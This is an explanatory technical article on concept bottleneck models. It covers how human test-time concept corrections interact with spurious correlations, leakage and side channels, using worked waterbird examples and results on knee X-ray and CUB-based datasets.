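# Spurious correlations in concept bottleneck models and whether human concept corrections remove them

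## How a concept bottleneck model works and what a concept correction changes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first uses an input, usually an image, to predict a set of concepts, which are properties that people named in advance, such as whether a bird has webbed feet or whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. It then uses only those concepts to predict the label the user wants to know, such as the bird's species or the severity of the arthritis. A person who notices a wrong concept can therefore overwrite it, which can change the predicted label.

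An ordinary neural network predicts the label directly from pixels, and it often relies on patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere. Much of the interest in CBMs comes from the hope that a doctor or a birdwatcher could notice the effect of such a pattern in the concepts and correct it. How well this works depends on which part of the model learned the pattern and on what a correction changes.

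Models from 2009 used this two-step approach to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach by taking an existing network, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit towards the value of its concept.

### One knee X-ray, step by step

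The model is f(g(x)), where x is the input image. The concept detector g turns the image into k numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept, and the label predictor f turns those numbers into a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ). Hats mark predictions, and c and y are the true values.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate severity. The medical review *Osteoarthritis* describes grade II as definite bone spurs with minimal narrowing of the joint, and grade III as moderate spurs, definite narrowing and some hardening of the bone. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest of the five grades, so their labels run from 0 to 3. Their ten concepts are findings that radiologists had already graded on the same images: bone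 spurs at four places around the joint, hardened bone at the same four places, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides.

Suppose an X-ray shows small spurs on the thighbone, slight narrowing on the inner side, and a bright speck at the edge of the shinbone that is only a flaw in the image. The detector g, a standard image network, returns ten numbers. Nine are about right, but the number for spurs on the inner shinbone is too high because of the speck. The label predictor f, a small three-layer network, takes the ten numbers and returns 1.9, close to a moderate case. Because f has no access to the image, it cannot detect this error, but a radiologist looking at the X-ray can.

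### Training the two parts

Training needs examples that carry both a label and concept values, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts from images, while f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Only at test time does f get predicted concepts as input. Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on g's predictions, which lets f adapt to g's typical errors. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

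Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

where i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts, L_Y measures the error in the label, and L_C measures the error in a concept. The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ goes to zero the model turns into an ordinary network whose middle layer need not mean anything, and as λ grows without limit the scheme approaches sequential training. In between, training can bend a concept away from its human meaning whenever the gain on the label outweighs the added concept loss.

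On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce task accuracy, the accuracy of the final label. The root mean square error was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network.

The other standard benchmark is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Most work uses the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept, with class-level concept labels, so every bird of a species gets the same values. The knee data instead have instance-level labels, which describe each X-ray separately.

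On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with about 24% for the independent and sequential models and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Concept accuracy, the share of concept values that g predicts correctly, was about 97% in all three CBMs.

### Overwriting a concept

At test time, a concept correction replaces a predicted concept value for one input with the value a person gives. Most papers call this a test-time intervention. In the notation of *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), S is the set of concepts the person corrects. The model replaces ĉ with a new list c̃, which holds the true value cⱼ for every concept j in S and the prediction ĉⱼ for all the others. The new output is f(c̃).

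In the example, the radiologist sets the shinbone spur to the value for "none", f runs again on the ten numbers, and the grade drops from 1.9 to perhaps 1.1. The correction doesn't change any parameter of f or g. If the next patient's X-ray has the same speck in the same place, g will predict a spur again.

Correcting a concept value also does not change the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues imagine a model with swelling among its concepts. Swelling does not cause osteoarthritis, but giving the model the true value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade because the two tend to occur together. In a standard CBM, correcting one concept also does not change the model's estimates of the others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives the example of a bird with a black crown, which usually has a black throat as well. Correcting the crown concept leaves the estimate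 for the throat unchanged.

For a yes-or-no concept, g usually computes a logit ℓ, which can be any real number, and the probability that the concept is present is 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes these logits as input. A person's answer is 0 or 1, which can't be converted to a finite logit because no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore replace the concept's logit with the 95th percentile of the logits g produced for that concept over the training data if the concept is present, and with the 5th percentile if it is absent.

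They call this rule ad hoc, and it may understate rare attributes. They kept attributes that occur in as few as 10 of the 200 species, or 5%. For an attribute that rare, the 95th percentile is roughly the lowest value among birds that have it, so correcting it to "present" may mark it as only barely present. When they connected f to the probabilities instead, which a person can overwrite directly, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

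### What corrections achieved on ordinary test data

In their 2020 experiments, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true values from the dataset. They corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on held-out images. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections but best with all ten, as one would expect, because its f had been trained on true concept values, which full correction supplies.

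Knees are a favourable case, though, because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the true concepts nearly determine the label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave all ten true concept values to an independently trained f and measured an error of only 0.16.

One knee model got slightly worse when corrected. Koh and colleagues had trained it jointly with λ = 0.01, where their normal setting for knees was 1, and they attribute the failure to concepts that no longer lined up with the true ones. With so little weight on the concept loss, not much holds the bone-spur unit to the scale of actual bone spurs. Its value may come to stand for a mixture of findings, or for overall severity, and f adapts to whatever that mixture is. A true bone-spur value in that slot is then a number on the wrong scale. (The value 0.01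 is not bad in itself. It was the normal setting for the birds, where the losses have a different form.)

Any f trained on predicted concepts has a milder version of the same problem, because true values are distributed differently from predictions. A correction therefore introduces a small distribution shift, a difference between the data f was trained on and the data it receives in use. Accuracy before correction is a poor predictor of how well f will handle this shift. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f with a linear one, accuracy without corrections stayed about the same but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

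*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this effect, called intervenability, as the average of L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y) over test inputs, where c′ is the list of concept values after the correction. Intervenability is positive when corrections reduce the error, and it would be slightly negative for the λ = 0.01 knee model.

On the bird dataset, CUB, Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of attributes at once, such as everything about wing colour, and chose the groups at random. The independent and sequential models improved only after several groups had been corrected, and the joint model that fed logits to f did not improve. Shin and colleagues later halved the error on CUB by correcting 43 randomly chosen attributes, but needed only 12 when they started with the attributes for which g's predictions were least certain. *Concepts'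 Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty on surplus information in the concepts and reports that accuracy rises with each additional group corrected.

Park's model, which has shown the steepest gains so far, learns which concepts tend to occur together and uses this to update the remaining concepts after each correction. Five corrections raised its accuracy on CUB from 72% to 96.9%, while a standard model with strictly yes-or-no concepts rose from 67% to 76.8%. Part of this faster gain must come from the class-level labels. They give every bird of a species the same attributes, so each correction rules out many species at once. Corrections based on a real bird in poor light would not rule out species so cleanly.

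### Spurious correlations, shortcuts, leakage and side channels

In all these experiments, the test images resembled the training images. The harder cases involve a spurious correlation, an association in the training data that does not hold where people use the model. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) gives the usual example, in which many photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, though waterbirds also appear on land.

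A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because of a spurious correlation in the data. A model trained on such data may or may not learn the shortcut. *ShortKit-ML* cites models that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model is least useful for patients who have not yet been treated. Many machine-learning papers also call shortcuts confounders, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, although that word has a narrower meaning in causal analysis.

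The knee X-rays give models many possible shortcuts. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models predicted with surprising accuracy, from Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees contain no such information, so the models must have used unintended patterns in the data.

Leakage is information about the label that reaches f through or around the concepts without being part of their meaning. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by training a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so f should have done no better than chance, but it reached 69% accuracy. It could do this because g outputs probabilities, and a 9 may look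 a little more like a 4 than a 0 does. These small differences carry information about which digit is in the image, and f learned to use it even though g was not trained on the odd-or-even task.

Joint training makes this worse. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck. The true value of one concept predicts the grade with an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single predicted value evidently carried much of the image's information about the grade, and a correction that overwrites the value also deletes all of that information.

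A side channel is a path from input to label that does not pass through the named concepts. Some designers add one deliberately because their list of concepts is too short to determine the label. Koh and colleagues already recognized the drawback that this direct path may use the same concept the person is trying to correct.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that such extra information is often worth having. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the CUB concepts and gave one model 500 additional units with no assigned meaning. It reached a task accuracy of 73%, against 48% for an independent CBM with the same 22 concepts. It also responded well to corrections, which required an extra loss term that penalises label errors when all the concepts are set to their true values. Without this term, corrections had almost no effect in models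 with large side channels.

This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. It does not show whether the extra units represent beak shapes or backgrounds, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training ones. Espinosa Zarlenga also explicitly leaves shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks.

### Repairing a prediction and repairing the model

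When a model has learned a shortcut, a correction might repair one prediction without repairing the model. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) similarly distinguishes "local" edits, which affect one input, from "global" edits, which change how the model treats every input.

Whether a correction fixes a single prediction is an empirical question. In the example, the speck caused g to predict one concept, bone spurs, incorrectly, and f gave that concept a reasonable weight, so overwriting one value was enough to fix the prediction. It would not have been enough if f had given bone spurs the wrong weight, or if the speck had also affected f by another route.

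By definition, a correction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the radiologist would have to notice the speck and repeat the correction on every X-ray that has one. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from the corrections it receives. A lasting repair requires a different operation, such as retraining or concept removal. Concept removal deletes a concept for all inputs when a person judges it irrelevant to the task. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* removes concepts by changing the weights that f gives them, which requires no new images.

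## A worked example: one shortcut in three parts of the model

The same shortcut can occur in the concept detector, the label predictor or a side channel, and a correction has a different effect in each place. The models below are hypothetical, and their weights are round numbers to keep the sums easy.

The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Half of the training photographs show waterbirds. The background is water for 88% of the waterbirds and land for 88% of the landbirds. The test image shows a landbird over water.

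The example imitates a real dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds from CUB photographs onto new backgrounds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the training images in each class have the typical background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network that reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the combination of class and background where it did worst, a measure called worst-group accuracy.

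One formula does all the work in the example:

logit = −3 + 2·feet + 4·water

Here feet is 1 if the bird has webbed feet, and water is 1 if the background is water. In this example, all waterbirds and no landbirds have webbed feet. The test image has feet = 0 and water = 1, so the logit is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73.

A model could easily learn these weights. Suppose the feet are hard to see, so the evidence about them matches the bird's class in only 73% of the training images, and these errors are independent of the background. With equally many birds of both classes, the best weight for a clue that matches the class in a share p of the images is 2·ln(p/(1 − p)). This gives weights of about 2 for the feet and 4 for the water, with a constant of −3. The formula therefore makes the best possible use of these two clues on the training data, and it fails only on birds with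 a background unusual for their class.

### The shortcut in the concept detector

Suppose the bottleneck has a single concept, "webbed feet", and the detector g computes it with the formula above. For the landbird over water, g returns 0.73. The label predictor f then computes −4 + 8·concept, which gives a logit of 1.85 and a probability of 0.86 for "waterbird".

Here f is sound, so correcting the concept completely repairs the prediction. A person who sees that the bird has no webbed feet sets the concept to 0, and the probability of "waterbird" drops to 0.02.

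The error returns with the next image of a landbird over water, as it did in the example of the speck on the knee X-ray. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives this recurrence as its main objection to test-time corrections.

A memory of past corrections can reduce the repetition. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) store each correction with g's internal encoding of the image and reapply it when a new image has a similar encoding. On handwritten digits whose colours were misleading, this raised task accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9%, while fine-tuning the model reached 88.1%. In the bird example, if the background dominates the encoding, a waterbird over water may have an encoding similar to the stored landbird's and wrongly receive its correction. Steinmann and colleagues set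 the similarity threshold to limit this kind of error.

### The shortcut in the label predictor

Now the bottleneck has two concepts, "webbed feet" and "water", and g detects both perfectly. This time f uses the formula, so it gives the landbird over water a 0.73 probability of being a waterbird.

A person who checks the concepts finds no webbed feet and plenty of water, as g predicted, so there is nothing to correct. The only way to change the answer through the concepts is to enter a false value. Setting water to 0 gives a logit of −3 and a probability of 0.05.

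A truthful correction replaces a predicted value with the true one, while a counterfactual edit sets a concept to any value, true or not, to find out how the label would change. Papers often call both interventions. Koh and colleagues make a counterfactual edit when they ask whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not predicted a bone spur. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat truthful corrections as the special case in which the new value is the true one.

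The edit "no water" is a good diagnostic because it shows how heavily f relies on the background. It is an awkward repair because the person has to already know that water is irrelevant to the task and misreport the photograph to get the correct bird label.

### Deleting the water weight

Deleting the weight on the "water" concept removes the concept for good and changes the formula to −3 + 2·feet. Landbirds now correctly get 0.05 on any background. But every waterbird gets a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the model calls all of them landbirds, including those over water, which used to get 0.95.

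This happens because deleting the weight is the same as setting water to 0 in every image. The constant of −3 works only with a water term that adds 4 in half of the training images, or 2 on average. Raising the constant to −1 restores that average. Waterbirds then get 0.73 and landbirds 0.27, whatever the background. The model in this example needs no other refitting.

The damage also depends on how f codes the background, which is an arbitrary choice. If f represented water as +1 and land as −1, the formula −1 + 2·feet + 2·background would give the same answer as the original for every image. Deleting the background term from this version would do no harm, because zero lies halfway between water and land.

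Removing concepts from real models has both lowered and raised accuracy. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), zeroing the concept "cat" in a linear model trained on beds with cats cut its accuracy on beds from 78% to zero. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), keeping only bird concepts raised accuracy on landbirds over water from 71.3% to 86.6%.

### The shortcut in a side channel

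The last version uses the same formula, but "water" is no longer a named concept. The bottleneck holds only "webbed feet", which g detects correctly, and f also receives an unnamed feature z that is 1 when the image contains water. The label logit is −3 + 2·feet + 4·z, so the landbird over water again gets a waterbird probability of 0.73.

The person sees one concept, "webbed feet: absent", next to the prediction "waterbird". The concept's value is correct, so confirming it changes nothing. Water has no value that the person could overwrite, even with a false one. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model of this type, in which a correction updates only the path from concepts to label and leaves the side channel at its predicted value.

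Users of that model can switch the side channel off. If f had never been trained with it off, setting z to 0 would lower f's output for every waterbird to 0.27, just as deleting the water weight did. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses this by switching the side channel off at random during training, so that f also learns to predict from the concepts alone.

### When a truthful correction helps

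For a linear f, correcting the concepts in a set S changes the label logit by

Σ_{j∈S} wⱼ (cⱼ − ĉⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight f gives to concept j. If the prediction was already right, the term is zero. The constant and the side channel do not appear in the sum, so a correction cannot touch them. A truthful correction can be relied on to help only where g mispredicted a concept and f uses that concept properly.

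If f does not use the concepts properly, whether a correction helps is a matter of chance. Take the model with the shortcut in its label predictor, and suppose g mistakes a blue sky behind a landbird for water. The correction "no water" improves the prediction by lowering the probability of "waterbird" from 0.73 to 0.05. Now suppose fog hides the water behind another landbird. The model gives 0.05, which is right only because g missed the water. If a careful person notices the water and correctly changes the concept to 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the prediction becomes wrong.

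In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call this intervention harm. They measure it as intervenability with the sign reversed, so a positive value means corrections increased the error. They distinguish the harm that remains after a person corrects every concept from the harm after a person corrects only some. The harm after partial correction matters more in practice, since few people will check hundreds of concepts.

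Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had earlier proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. The side channel should carry all the label information that the concepts lack, and the information in each concept should stay in its own unit. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the first condition holds almost exactly and the second holds exactly. Their proof uses a model in which correcting a concept changes how f combines it with the fixed side channel, so the correction moves the error instead of removing it.

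### Mixed cases

A shortcut seldom affects only one part of the model. Suppose g computes "webbed feet" with the contaminated formula but detects "water" correctly, and f applies the same formula to these two values. For the landbird over water, f receives 0.73 and 1, and returns 0.92. Correcting "webbed feet" to 0 lowers the output to 0.73. The average loss improves, but the predicted label is still "waterbird", so a study that measures accuracy would find no benefit.

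Removal can also fail here, even with refitting. With the water weight deleted and the constant moved to −1, the label logit for this image is −1 + 2·0.73, or 0.46, which gives a probability of 0.61. The model still misclassifies the image because the "webbed feet" value depends on the water. Enouen and Galhotra list this as one of two ways removal fails. The other is that the model relied too heavily on the deleted concept to do well without it.

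De Felice and colleagues tested a shortcut in both parts by colouring handwritten digits so that all odd digits were green in training and all even digits were green at test time. The models predicted the number and the colour, and from these whether the digit was odd or even. Correcting the colour had no effect in any model. Correcting the number raised task accuracy to about 90% in their own model, from which a language model had removed the link between colour and label. The models that kept this link gained less. This fits the arithmetic, in which a truthful correction overrides the errors of a faulty detector but not those of a faulty label predictor.

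The two faults can also be harder to separate than in these formulas. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that f usually learns what a concept value means from g's own output. If the value for "curved beak" really follows the overall look of the species, f learns to use it as evidence of species. A true value for the beak then doesn't match the meaning f learned, just as a true bone-spur value didn't in the knee model with λ = 0.01. They did not test corrections, so this remains an argument about a precondition for corrections to work.

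### Telling the three apart

Task accuracy cannot show which part of the model contains the shortcut, because all three unmixed models classify birds correctly on their typical background and incorrectly on the other. Each would score 88% on images like the training data, 50% on a test set with balanced backgrounds, and 0% on its worst group.

Changing the background is more informative. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a test for Waterbirds that replaces water with land, or land with water, and leaves every pixel of the bird unchanged. In the example, putting the landbird on land corrects the label in all three models, but different intermediate values change in each.

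| Place of the shortcut | "Waterbird" before and after truthful correction | Effect of replacing water with land |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detector | 0.86, then 0.02 | "Webbed feet" falls from 0.73 to 0.05, and the label to 0.03 |
| Label predictor | 0.73, then 0.73 | "Water" falls from 1 to 0, as it should, and the label to 0.05 |
| Side channel | 0.73, then 0.73 | No named concept changes, but the label falls to 0.05 |

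An observer who cannot edit images can still read the weight of 4 on "water" if f is linear. A shortcut in g is harder to see, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) calls the lack of a systematic way to find one a limitation of all CBMs. Comparing predicted concepts with true ones helps only if the images include enough exceptions. Koh and colleagues noted that high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set can hide spurious correlations. In the example, the "webbed feet" detector is 88% accurate on images distributed like the training data but wrong on every exception.

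Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, suggest that the user first check whether some subset of the model's concepts is good enough to determine the right label. If so, the weights need repair, and otherwise the concepts do. This works for the first two rows of the table but does not cover the side channel, because the scheme assumes that the label depends on the image only through the concepts and their weights.

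An observer can look for a side channel by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from the named concepts alone, as Saralajew and colleagues do. In the example this must fail, because a function of the named concept "webbed feet" would give the same output for a landbird over water and a landbird over land, which have the same value for that concept, while the model gives them 0.73 and 0.05.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turn a similar idea into a score. They replace the side channel with values that do not depend on the image, for instance by averaging over its values in the training data, and measure how often the predicted label stays the same. In the example, this averaging gives every landbird 0.39 and every waterbird 0.61, so the label changes for exactly the birds on untypical backgrounds. The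 score is 50% on balanced images but 88% on images like the training data. A model can therefore look largely independent of its side channel in ordinary validation even when the side channel causes all its errors.

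## A bird dataset with misleading backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran the first test of how a shortcut affects trained CBMs. They built the TravelingBirds dataset to find out whether a bottleneck makes a model rely less on the background even when nobody corrects its concepts.

They started from CUB and used its outlines to cut each bird out of its photograph and paste it onto a picture from Places, a collection of scenes sorted by category. In the training set, each of the 200 species has its own randomly chosen scene category. For instance, all black-billed cuckoos appear on forest paths. For the test set, they shuffled the pairing, so the cuckoos appear in coffee shops instead.

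A few percent of the training images in Waterbirds break the pattern, but none in TravelingBirds do. A model that recognised only scenes would classify every TravelingBirds training image correctly and every test image incorrectly.

### How much the bottleneck helped

| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
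| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The ordinary network was the most accurate of the four models on CUB but the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where its accuracy was at least 13 percentage points below the others'. Its error was 45 points higher on TravelingBirds than on CUB, compared with an increase of 24 to 28 points for the CBMs. So the bottleneck helped, but the CBMs still misclassified almost half of the birds in TravelingBirds.

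Each bird has 112 concept values, so even a concept error of 3.4% means about four wrong values per bird, and 7.2% means about eight. Most values are also easy to get right by default. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent concepts at about 1 to 9, so a detector that always predicted "absent" would be right about nine times in ten.

In the independent CBM, the misleading backgrounds can only cause errors through the concept detector g. The model has no side channel, and its label predictor f learned from true concept values, none of which describes the background. This matches the case in the worked example where a truthful correction repairs the prediction. In the other two CBMs, f learned from g's output and could also have picked up the background, but their errors are about the same as the independent CBM's.

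The increases in the table may not be due to the shortcut alone, because the CUB figures come from separate models trained on ordinary photographs. Part of the increase may come from the pasting, or from scenes that are unfamiliar to the model regardless of the species they were paired with. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, found that unfamiliar scenes alone have an effect. They used a concept embedding model, a CBM variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one, and trained it on ordinary CUB photographs, so it had no artificial pairing to learn. When they moved the test birds onto TravelingBirds backgrounds, the lists for the same bird often changed considerably.

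### Why sharing a concept weakens the shortcut

Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to the fact that many species share each concept. Although each species appears on only one kind of background during training, each concept appears on many, which weakens its correlation with any one of them.

For example, suppose a dataset has ten photographs of each of eight species, and four of the species have webbed feet. Of these four, one always appears on an aircraft carrier, another in a sauna, the third on a forest path and the fourth in a coffee shop. The aircraft carrier identifies its species perfectly, because it appears in all ten photographs of that species and in no others. It is a much weaker clue to webbed feet, because it appears in only 10 of the 40 photographs of birds that have them.

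In general, with K species, equally many photographs of each, and a concept that m of the species share, the correlation between the concept and any one of its scenes is

√( (K − m) / (m(K − 1)) )

This is 1 when a single species has the concept, and 0.38 in the example. For the 200 species of CUB, it is 0.31 when 10 species share the concept and 0.14 when 40 do. Every concept in TravelingBirds belongs to at least 10 species, the minimum Koh and colleagues set for CUB to avoid sparse attributes, so each appears on at least 10 kinds of background.

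Sharing makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. Each training scene belongs to one species, and the class-level labels give that species one fixed set of concept values, so the scene still determines all 112 concepts exactly. A detector could get "webbed feet" right on every training image by memorizing a list of four scenes. The only protection is that a list of unrelated scenes is presumably harder to learn than the look of a foot. The doubled concept error suggests that the detectors learned some of these lists anyway, although unfamiliar backgrounds may explain part of the increase.

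### When sharing does not help

If only one species has a concept, that concept is as strongly correlated with the background as the species is, so predicting the concept first gives no protection against the spurious correlation.

Sharing a concept across species also fails when those species live in similar places. Suppose the four web-footed species were photographed at a lake, a harbour, a beach and a swamp respectively, and the other four species on dry land. Water then appears in all 40 photographs of web-footed birds and in no others, so its correlation with "webbed feet" is 1. Its correlation with any single web-footed species is only 0.38. The two values are swapped compared with the earlier example, so the concept now has the stronger link to the background. A bottleneck could make the model depend more on the background here.

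Real habitats are closer to this second arrangement, since webbed feet are useful in water. TravelingBirds chooses scenes at random, which favours a CBM because it breaks up this link between a bird's body and its habitat. Koh and colleagues call the dataset more adversarial than Waterbirds, and *AIM* (2025), which uses it to test a masking method for image networks, also describes it as a challenging adversarial setting. Those descriptions are accurate for an ordinary network.

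Koh and colleagues call the experiment a toy and stress that robustness depends on the concepts and the kind of shift, so they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. Background concepts are an obvious bad choice. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* describes a linear CBM that had background concepts and fully exploited the shortcut in Waterbirds.

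### Coloured backgrounds

In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) replaced the background of each CUB photograph with a plain colour. Each species has a randomly generated colour, which appears behind 80% of its training images. The share is also 80% in one test set, but 30% in the other.

| Model | Accuracy, 80% matching colours | Accuracy, 30% matching colours |
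|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| Independent CBM | 81.1% | 30.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 81.2% | 30.8% |
| Joint CBM | 83.6% | 32.9% |
| Their own model | 85.8% | 36.2% |

During training, their own model adds an output that predicts the species directly from the layers that also predict the concepts, and a penalty that pushes the internal representations of different concepts apart.

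The CBMs again did better than the ordinary network under the shift, but only by 3 to 5 points, compared with 13 to 15 on TravelingBirds. The results also varied by 2 to 3 points, so the advantage of the independent and sequential models is small. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou see the results as a promising sign that CBMs learn features that stay reliable across backgrounds.

The absolute scores are less encouraging. If every species has its own recognisable colour, a model that ignored the birds and used only the colour would score 80% on one test set and 30% on the other. All the standard models score within three points of 30%, which suggests that they relied very heavily on the colour.

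Two things could explain why the bottleneck helped less here. First, a plain colour is much easier to recognise than a type of scene, so a list of ten colours may not be hard to learn. Second, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used all 312 CUB attributes, including the rare ones that Koh and colleagues had dropped. An attribute that only two or three species share appears on only two or three main colours. No experiment has separated these explanations.

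They also tested face photographs in which blonde hair was correlated with the label "woman". On the shifted test set, the independent and sequential CBMs reached 76.2% and 76.1%, no better than the ordinary network's 76.3%, while the joint CBM reached 80.1%. This task has only two classes, so a concept cannot be shared across many classes with different shortcuts. The independent and sequential results are therefore what one would expect from the sharing argument, but the joint model's gain needs another explanation.

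A more recent comparison on CUB also gave mixed results. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a post-hoc CBM (a CBM built from an already trained network) under geometric and semantic changes to the images. The bottleneck changed what the model was sensitive to but did not make it consistently more robust. The experiment did not plant a correlation in the training data, so it is evidence about general robustness, not about shortcuts.

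### Correcting concepts on TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues reported results of corrections only for the knee X-rays and ordinary CUB, not for TravelingBirds, even though their independent model's errors there are of the kind that corrections should repair. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou say they test corrections on their coloured backgrounds, but the plot captions in their appendix describe image corruptions such as noise and blur.

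Two papers from 2025 ran corrections on TravelingBirds. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) started with a joint CBM that had a linear f. Its accuracy was 51.8%, the same as that of Koh and colleagues' joint model. They then trained a set of small decision trees to imitate f. The trees take yes-or-no concepts as input and reached 47.9% accuracy without corrections. The trees also show which combinations of up to three concepts matter most for a given image, and a simulated person corrects those concepts first.

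The trees overtook the linear model after one corrected combination. After seven, they matched the accuracy that the linear model reached after 30. Shen and colleagues suggest that the trees are "potentially" undoing a spurious correlation that the linear f had learned.

This explanation is weakly supported. The trees also overtook the linear model on ordinary CUB, after three combinations, even though CUB has no artificial pairing of species and scenes. The corrections differed too, since the trees received zeros and ones while the linear model received the percentile values that had already made corrections less effective on CUB. Shen and colleagues name binary values as one cause of the difference. The experiment shows that corrections can raise accuracy on TravelingBirds, but not that they do so by undoing the background shortcut.

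*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of model. It measured accuracy both on images that keep the training pairing and on images that break it, a comparison missing from the 2020 experiment. It also tested a version of the dataset with only 22 of the 112 concepts.

With all 112 concepts, no corrections and the pairing between birds and backgrounds broken, standard CBMs did better than MixCEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model. MixCEM is a concept embedding model that relies less on image-specific information when it is uncertain about a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that standard CBMs do well because they give f only one value per concept, which can carry little information about the background. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a hybrid CBM also did better than MixCEM here, and hybrid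 CBMs have extra unnamed units that could carry background information to f.

With only 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model, both with and without corrections. The models' ranking therefore depends on how many concepts they have, which fits the original warning about the choice of concepts.

Correcting every concept in a standard CBM necessarily removes all effect of the background, because f then receives only values supplied by the person. This is less impressive than it seems on TravelingBirds, because the concept labels are class-level. A full set of corrections therefore gives f the standard description of the species, which nearly identifies it.

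Partial corrections are a harder test. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts and compared each model with a baseline that used only the corrected concepts and ignored the image. Only MixCEM and IntCEM (a concept embedding model trained with simulated corrections) always stayed above this baseline on both versions of the dataset. Each of the other models fell below it at some point, where the corrected concepts alone gave better predictions than the model did using them together with the image.

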